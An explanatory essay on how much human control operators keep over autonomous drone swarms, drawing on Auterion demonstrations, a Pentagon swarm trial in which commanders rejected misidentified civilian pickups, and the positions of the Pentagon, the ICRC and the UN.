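The operator of a military swarm may have only seconds to correct a mistake, so the decisions they make before handing over control matter a lot. Katrina Manson's August 2026 report for Bloomberg, which InternetUA (2026) published in Ukrainian, describes a demonstration by the drone-software company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. A camera on the lead drone sent back a picture of a tank. The operator marked five patches of pixels on the tank, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew 200 metres without further control and hit the tank one after another, each following its own patch.

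The operator had selected a particular tank, and the drones would have followed it if it had moved. The software tracks the tank's appearance, not the reason for attacking it, so it would still match the tank if the crew climbed out and surrendered. At 20 metres a second, the drones would cover 200 metres in ten seconds, leaving a person very little time to notice the surrender, decide to call off the attack and get a message to all five drones.

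The operator can also leave the choice of target to the software and set a broader limit, such as a boundary on a map. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone whose software selected a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a human had drawn. A boundary limits where a mistake can happen, but not what the drone may hit inside it. The person who draws it also has to judge who might enter the area after the drone takes off.

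Auterion's January 2026 strike on three simulated tanks, shown in the Pentagon's video, was closer to the first arrangement. Army Recognition reports that the operator also authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach.

The Pentagon says Swarm Forge, its current programme of swarm trials, keeps a human "on the loop". An unnamed defence official told Manson that the software can find and attack a target autonomously but that a human commander confirms the choice. In a June trial, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the permitted area, and the commanders refused. The official thought that training on white Toyota pickups in the desert had caused the mistake.

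Confirmation worked in this case, but the commanders shouldn't have been the only safeguard. A short program can compare a vehicle's coordinates with a boundary and reject everything outside it, which would give commanders more time to judge whether a pickup inside the boundary is civilian, a harder task. Commanders in a trial also expect mistakes, because the purpose of the trial is to find them. In a battle, a commander with a workload like the one Adams and colleagues measured might have to judge many proposals quickly and start to approve them by habit.

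Governments and critics disagree about how much of this a person has to control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean approving every strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended stricter rules in 2021, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the targets, the area and the duration, and human supervision that lets people intervene and switch the weapon off in time. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in 2025 for international law to ban machines that can take human lives without human control.

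The main military argument for handing over control is that an enemy can jam the radio link. A drone that needs permission at the last moment is then useless, while one that already has its target can continue. But jamming also blocks a recall, so an operator is least able to stop the drones that most need autonomy. A time limit, after which the drones break off unless they hear otherwise, would limit how long an outdated decision could remain in force, though it would do little in an attack that lasts ten seconds.

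Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Manson that a human commander currently checks every target the software finds before allowing a strike, although the technology can already do the whole job without one. He considers whether to use it that way a political decision and doesn't want the company to join that debate. But companies also make decisions that affect who dies. If a commander in the June trial had approved a strike on one of the white pickups, the mistake would have begun earlier, with the people who chose the training pictures, and the commander might have had only a few seconds and a small image in which to notice it.
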